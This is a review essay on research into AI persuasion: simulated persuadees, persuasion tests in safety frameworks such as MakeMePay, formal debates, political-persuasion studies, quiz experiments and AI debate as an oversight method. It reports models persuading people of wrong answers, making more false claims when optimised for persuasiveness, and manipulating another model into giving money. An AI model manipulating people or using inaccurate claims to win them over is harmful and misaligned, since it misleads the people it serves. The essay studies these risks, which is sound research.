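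The wording of the task also had a large effect. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite played the poster, it wrongly accepted a reply in 38% of all cases. When it predicted the poster's reaction as an outside observer, it wrongly predicted acceptance in only 9% of cases, but wrongly predicted rejection in 38%. Some of the models' errors may be unavoidable, since a human stand-in would also find it hard to guess what changed a stranger's mind, but the study didn't test human stand-ins.

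In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their beliefs again after every message in a conversation with GPT-5. About half of the people's beliefs hardly changed. The others tended to shift a lot early on and then drift part of the way back.

The researchers then tested simulated persuadees with a persuader that gave no reasons and only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the claim. An ordinary language model playing the persuadee moved 7.6 points further on a 100-point scale in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. In one conversation about internet censorship, it moved less than half a point in response to GPT-5's arguments and 89 points in response to the repetition.

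Moore and colleagues also built a persuadee that keeps its beliefs outside the language model, in a network of connected probabilities. For example, the belief that short videos harm attention supports the belief that social media make people stupid. A language model splits each message into claims, and fixed rules turn these into small changes in the probabilities. The language model then writes a reply that fits the new beliefs. Bare repetition moved this persuadee 6.9 points less than GPT-5's arguments did.

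Changing the persuadee also changed which persuader looked best. The researchers compared the repeating program with five frontier models from 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The program came second of the six when the persuadee was an ordinary language model, and last when the persuadee was the probability network.

It is less certain that the network behaves like a person. It scored 81 out of 100 for human likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 65 for the ordinary persuadee, but a language model, GPT-5.4, gave those scores. When the researchers compared simulated and real people who started with similar beliefs, the network's predictions were only slightly more accurate than the ordinary model's.

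### Persuasion scores in safety assessments

Despite these problems, rules for releasing powerful models now cover manipulation. Dementaviciute and colleagues report that providers who sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to assessing harmful manipulation as one of several systemic risks.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets capability thresholds for several kinds of misuse, including harmful manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Version 3.1 came out in April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis that criticises the framework for relying on the company's internal judgement. Google DeepMind (2026) calls its manipulation threshold "exploratory" and describes experiments with human participants that separately measure how well a model manipulates and how often it tries.

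In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it would handle persuasion risks outside its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its main tests for severe risks. It would rely instead on its rules for model behaviour, investigations of misuse and limits on political campaigning. An AI safety researcher told Fortune (2025) that this seemed reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before a model's release. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* does include a risk tier for harmful manipulation.

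A high score on MakeMePay is evidence that a model can persuade another model to give it money and will do so when asked, but a low score may mean only that the model refused. Refusal is reassuring in a chatbot that runs only with its developer's safeguards, but less so in a model whose weights are public, because other people can retrain it to stop refusing.

Developers can separate a model's ability to persuade from its willingness to do so by testing it both before and after its final safety training, as OpenAI has done with MakeMePay and MakeMeSay. Outside researchers usually have only the released model, but they can count how often it declines, including indirect refusals such as corrections, and separately report its success on the remaining attempts.

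Even a careful score of this kind measures success only against a particular simulated persuadee. Dementaviciute and colleagues could check the model judge against human verdicts on only one of the nine tests, Rationale. The judge agreed with people 77% of the time, but those people were comparing written justifications, so their verdicts can't show how many people would give money to the con artist in MakeMePay.

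## When a model persuades, is it because its reasoning is better?

In short paid conversations, language models can change people's opinions more than expert human persuaders can. They may do this by giving better reasons, but an argument can also persuade people despite a serious flaw. Suppose a friend again wants to stop Dana from walking to the bakery on Sunday.

| Fault | What the friend says | What is wrong |
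|---|---|---|
| False premise | "There's a sign on the door saying they shut on Sundays." | There is no sign. If there were, it would be a good reason to stay at home. |
| Bad step | "They close early on Saturdays, so they'll be shut on Sunday." | The premise is true but hardly supports the conclusion. |
| Sheer quantity | Fifteen true facts about the bakery, from the age of its oven to the price of its rye bread | Almost none of them concerns Sunday, but together they make the friend sound well informed. |

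A fact-checker would catch only the missing sign. To learn why a model persuades, researchers have to measure something besides the change of opinion, and what they measure determines which faults they can find.

### Students and models under formal rules

Robinson and colleagues ran their debates on a platform called PERSUASIO, using a formal theory of dialogue that Henry Prakken published in 2006. Debaters write freely, but every sentence has to count as one of six moves.

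| Move | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | "The bakery will be shut tomorrow." |
| Why | "Why do you think so?" |
| Since | "Because it was shut on the last thirty Sundays." |
| Question | "What do you make of the poster?" |
| Concede | "I accept that it will be shut." |
| Retract | "I no longer say that it will be shut." |

The platform keeps a list of what each debater has asserted or conceded. The debate is a draw if neither debater has conceded the opponent's opening claim or retracted their own within 40 turns, or within 30 minutes when a person is taking part.

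GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium each competed in three forms: alone, as a team of agents that drafted and selected replies, and as a team that could also look up earlier political arguments. With the 13 students, that made 22 debaters. All the debates were about the role of government in healthcare, immigration and welfare, and 144 of the 192 were between two models. Crowd workers then compared 1,386 pairs of four-turn excerpts, with seven people judging each pair, for a total of 9,702 judgements.

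Robinson and colleagues conclude that polish in the models' arguments doesn't reliably mean sound logic. Their main evidence is that the nine systems took the top nine places in the crowd workers' ranking but not in the formal one. However, the systems couldn't have placed any higher as a group, so any difference in how the formal ranking orders them relative to the other entrants will look like a decline.

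| | Crowd workers' ranking | Formal ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Places of the nine systems | 1 to 9 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 8, 11, 12, 13, 14 |
| Average place of the systems | 5 | 8 |
| Average place of the students | 16 | 14 |
| Students in the top ten | 1 | 5 |

A student came first in the formal ranking, but students also filled the last eight places, and the systems did better on average. The formal top ten included six students according to the paper's text, but five according to its table.

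The two rankings have a rank correlation of 0.40, calculated from the published places. The correlation is 0.04 among the students alone and −0.37 among the nine systems, though with so few systems the negative figure could easily be chance. The systems tend to place above the students in both rankings, which otherwise have little in common.

The places in the formal ranking are also uncertain. Each student debated only five or six times, and the strengths of the debaters in places 5 to 11 differ by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Mistral systems, which came second, fifth and eighth, didn't debate the students. Robinson and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and report no significance tests for the gap between the rankings.

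Even a precise formal ranking wouldn't measure logic directly. If a debater says the bakery will be shut because the baker is a Capricorn, the platform records the reason without checking whether it supports the claim, and only the opponent can object.

A debater can also lose with good arguments if it agrees too readily. Each model decided for itself whether it had conceded, and some models may be more deferential than others. The teams were also at risk because one agent drafted three sentences conceding each claim the opponent made, and another agent chose which of all the drafted sentences to send. The second agent's instructions ranked concessions as the least persuasive move, but one badly chosen concession could end the debate.

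In debates with students, GPT-4o labelled the students' moves, but its macro-F1 was only about 0.6 on a test of 60 sentences. Much of the confusion was between "why" and "question". Neither move can end a debate, so the mislabelling probably did less damage than one would expect from the score.

The teams that could look up arguments provide the clearest evidence that the two rankings really differ. The GPT-4o and Grok versions came first and second with the crowd workers but 13th and 14th under the formal rules, while the Mistral version did about equally well in both. Looking persuasive in an excerpt and avoiding defeat in a formal debate seem to be different skills, but the study is weak evidence that the models reasoned badly.

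### More claims, and more false ones

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in Science in 2025, has much better evidence about premises. British adults discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models. The researchers had GPT-4o extract every fact-checkable claim, and they call the number of these claims in a conversation its information density. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated the accuracy of all 466,769 claims from 0 to 100. The 81% of claims that scored above 50 were counted as accurate.

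Two professional fact-checkers repeated the work on 198 messages. According to the preprint of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87 and their accuracy ratings with the automated ones at 0.84. The agreement is good, but all the messages came from one model, and the researchers chose them to range from wholly false to wholly true. The correlation would probably be lower in a random sample, where most claims are accurate.

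Each model received one of eight sets of instructions at random. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out the listener's views before arguing both did worse than the plain instruction. Across the eight sets, each extra claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

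Training also made models more persuasive. In one method, a second model, called a reward model, predicted how much each of at least 12 possible replies would change the listener's view, and the system sent the reply with the highest prediction. This raised the average effect of two open Llama models by 2.3 points, from 7.3. It made the smaller one, Llama 3.1 8B, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For commercial models, the average gain was only 0.6 points.

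Developers' own training made a larger difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are thought to be the same size. By comparison, using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points, and giving the model personal information about the listener added 0.4.

The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

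| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model added to Llama | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama trained to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3, possibly chance | +4.9 |

Asking for facts also made claims less accurate. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62% of the time when it was told to use facts and evidence, and 78% of the time under the other instructions. This may be because a model runs out of well-supported claims and starts to include doubtful ones, though the study didn't test this.

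We can't conclude that the most persuasive models replaced true claims with false ones. The researchers also estimated what happens when a persuader combines the most effective model, training and instructions. The last two rows of the table are products of the published averages, so they are approximate.

| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
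| Claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share rated inaccurate | 16% | 30% |
| Accurate claims | About 5 | About 16 |
| Inaccurate claims | About 1 | About 7 |

Listeners in the most persuasive conditions heard about three times as many true claims as usual and about seven times as many false ones, and either kind could have changed their minds.

To test whether falsehoods caused the persuasion, the researchers told one Llama model to make information up. The share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points and persuasion fell by 0.7, which could be chance. The test was weak because a rise of 2.5 points adds only half a false claim to a conversation with 20 claims. The researchers also found that conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. False claims were therefore no more persuasive than true ones, but they may have been just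 as persuasive.

The number of claims doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning either. Twenty relevant facts can make a stronger case than five, and people who change their minds because of them may be responding sensibly. But the count also includes irrelevant facts, such as the age of the bakery's oven. The same doubt applies to the experiment with debating champions, where limiting the AI to human length and speed reduced both the number of claims it made and its persuasive effect.

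### Right answers and wrong ones

Most political questions have no known right answer, so it's hard to say whether a persuaded listener moved closer to the truth. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used quiz questions, which do have one. (An earlier version of the paper listed Schoenegger as first author.) People answered ten two-option questions, either alone or while chatting with a persuader, who was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. The persuader had to argue for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others, chosen at random. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they were arguing for.

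| Quiz takers' accuracy | Alone | With a human persuader | With Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader argues for the right answer | 70.2% | 78.0% | 82.4% |
| Persuader argues for the wrong answer | 70.2% | 62.4% | 55.1% |

Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for a wrong one. It had more room to lower accuracy, because about 70% of the answers participants gave alone were right and only 30% were wrong. If nobody moved away from the answer the persuader recommended, Claude corrected 41% of the wrong answers (12.2/29.8) and changed 22% of the right answers to wrong ones (15.1/70.2), compared with 26% and 11% for human persuaders.

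By this calculation, persuaders were roughly twice as successful when they argued for the right answer. Their arguments may have been better, but even a poor argument can be enough to persuade someone who half remembers the right answer.

Overall, the quiz takers didn't benefit from Claude's greater skill. Across both kinds of question, people advised by Claude scored 68.8% on average, slightly less than the 70.2% average for both people working alone and people advised by human persuaders.

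A sound argument can't have a false conclusion, so every argument for a wrong answer contains either a false premise or a step that doesn't guarantee its conclusion. Whenever Claude persuaded someone of a wrong answer, it succeeded despite one of these. The scores don't show which, or how many right answers Claude defended with bad arguments.

Liu and colleagues tested whether wording could explain why Claude was more persuasive than humans. People chose the answer being argued for nearly 8 points more often when Claude was the persuader. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for human persuaders, and used more words of complete certainty, such as "completely" and "totally". In a statistical model that included five features of the text, only these words of certainty made a statistically significant contribution, accounting for about 1.4 points of the gap. The researchers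 suggest that Claude's confident wording partly explains its success.

Length may matter more than confident wording, since the estimate for word count was over three times as large, at 4.8 points, but it was so uncertain that it could be zero. The researchers also didn't vary the wording at random, so confident words may just accompany something else that persuades. In a follow-up, DeepSeek V3 used words of certainty even more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall. DeepSeek was better than humans at persuading people of wrong answers and not clearly better at persuading them of right ones, although the human results came from the earlier experiment.

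People learned to distrust the models. Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point with each question after that. Nearly all of the decline came from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After a quiz taker had confidently kept a right answer despite Claude's arguments, they agreed with Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Human persuaders saw no such drop. A bad argument can therefore reduce a model's later influence if the listener already knows enough to recognise that it is bad.

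### Giving the other side a persuader

The quiz takers heard only one persuader. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared that arrangement with a debate, using difficult questions about science-fiction stories, each with one right and one wrong answer. The persuaders could read the story, but the judge couldn't. In a "consultancy", the judge could question a single model, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. In a debate, two copies of the same model argued for opposite answers.

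| Judge's accuracy | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| One persuader | 54% | 78% |
| Two opposing persuaders | 76% | 88% |

The researchers then made the persuaders stronger, mainly by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model predicted the judge would like best. They had no access to the right answers at this stage and selected only for persuasiveness. The model judge became less accurate as lone persuaders grew more successful, but more accurate as debaters did.

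The judge's accuracy falls with a lone persuader because a persuader that always wins leaves the judge with the right answer only when it is arguing for that answer, which is half the time. In a debate, both sides become more persuasive, so accuracy depends on whether the extra skill helps the right side more.

Khan and colleagues measured this with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. Suppose a model's rating is *g* points higher when it argues for right answers than when it argues for wrong ones. If it debates a copy of itself, the chance that the right side wins is

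1 / (1 + 10^(−*g*/400)).

With no gap, this is 50%. A gap of 100 points gives 64%, and a gap of 200 gives 76%, which is about the accuracy in the table. The gap was larger for models with higher overall ratings, so the more persuasive models also had a bigger advantage when they were right.

This is the best evidence that persuasion can track truth. The amount of text can't explain the result, because each debater had half as many words per argument as the lone persuader, so the judge read at most 900 words in either arrangement. The questions also had known answers, unlike the appeal cases in the legal study of content and form, so the researchers could tell whether the winning side was right.

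But the result depends on the evidence available to the judge. Software marked every quotation that exactly matched the story, and judges were told to trust only those. Khan and colleagues point out that without this tool, the debater on the wrong side could invent a different story in which its answer was correct. A political conversation or a quiz chat has no such tool. A debater can also mislead with a genuine quotation by leaving out the next sentence, but here an opponent who had read the story could supply it.

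When human judges chose the wrong answer in debates, it was usually because the debater defending the right answer argued poorly, often with badly chosen quotations. This suggests that judges did respond to the evidence. But the debaters were models from 2023, trained to be helpful and honest, and Khan and colleagues don't know whether debate would work with models that set out to deceive. They also cite three earlier experiments with less encouraging results. In two, debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard reading questions, and the third found no benefit from debates between language models.

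### Arguing well without following the argument

A model might also persuade people without being able to say what makes an argument good. De Wynter and Yuan (2026), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, tested this with informal debates between people and models. The models argued coherently and changed the beliefs of both their opponents and the audience. But when the researchers tested them on the same debates, the models couldn't show that they understood how good an argument was or whether it had supporting premises.

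De Wynter and Yuan's results suggest that an agent can keep up a convincing dialogue without knowing what it is talking about, but they don't show that the models' arguments were bad. Plenty of people argue well but would struggle to label their premises afterwards. Failing to recognise whether a premise exists is stronger evidence of poor understanding than failing to match a quality rating, since even human raters often disagree about quality.

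People who knew or suspected that they were dealing with an AI were more critical of its arguments, unlike the participants in Tomaino's experiments.

Models also use the language of reasoning when nobody has asked them to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations between users and five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025. The opening questions came from Reddit posts about marketing, politics and mental health, and from posts asking for explanations. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the persuasive techniques in a reply, using a list of 40.

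| | Models | Popular Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|
| At least one technique | 99.96% | 63.4% |
| Logical appeal | 68.9% | 22.6% |

Reddit users relied more on negative emotions and personal testimony than the models did. When the researchers told the models to be persuasive, logical appeals rose to 77.4%, and invitations to reflect on the question fell by 17.6 points to 3.7%.

The 99.96% figure is less alarming than it sounds because the list of techniques includes encouragement, compliments and framing, and almost any helpful advice will contain at least one of them. In conversations about mental health, where encouragement is to be expected, the models used it in 53.1% of their replies. Most of these replies may not count as persuasion without a goal of influencing anyone. Poungpeth and colleagues also note that a reply containing a technique isn't necessarily persuasive, and no one tested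 whether the replies changed real people's minds.

An argument can be labeled a "logical appeal" even if its reasoning is bad. For example, "They close early on Saturdays, so they'll be shut on Sunday" is a logical appeal, even though the conclusion doesn't follow. The audit shows that models sound as if they are reasoning far more often than Reddit users do, which could make them persuasive whether or not the reasoning holds up.

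### The fault that nobody checked

The studies differ in which of the three faults they could have found.

| | False premises | Bad steps | Quantity of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson and colleagues | Only if the opponent objects | Only if the opponent objects | No, but turns had a limit of five sentences |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Yes | No | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | No, only false answers | No | Number of words only |
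| Khan and colleagues | Partly, through checked quotations | Only if the opponent objects | Held equal by word limits |
| de Wynter and Yuan | No | No, only whether models can recognise support | No |
| Poungpeth and colleagues | No | No | No |

None of these studies directly checked whether a persuader's reasons supported its conclusion and then compared the result with how much people changed their views. The 91,000 political conversations would be a good place to start, because the researchers have already extracted the claims and checked their accuracy. Annotators could mark which claims are relevant to the position being argued. Suppose two conversations each contain 20 accurate claims, but 16 are relevant in one and only 4 in the other. If listeners are following the argument, the first should persuade more. If both persuade equally, listeners are probably responding to the number of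 claims.

Even then, listeners who respond to quantity wouldn't necessarily be irrational. People who know many details about something often have experience with it, so Dana might reasonably think that a friend who knows the age of the bakery's oven and the price of its rye bread also knows when it opens. Detail is a poorer sign of knowledge in a language model, which can produce fifteen details about any bakery in seconds and may have made some of them up. In the political conversations, the models that offered the most facts tended to offer the least reliable ones.
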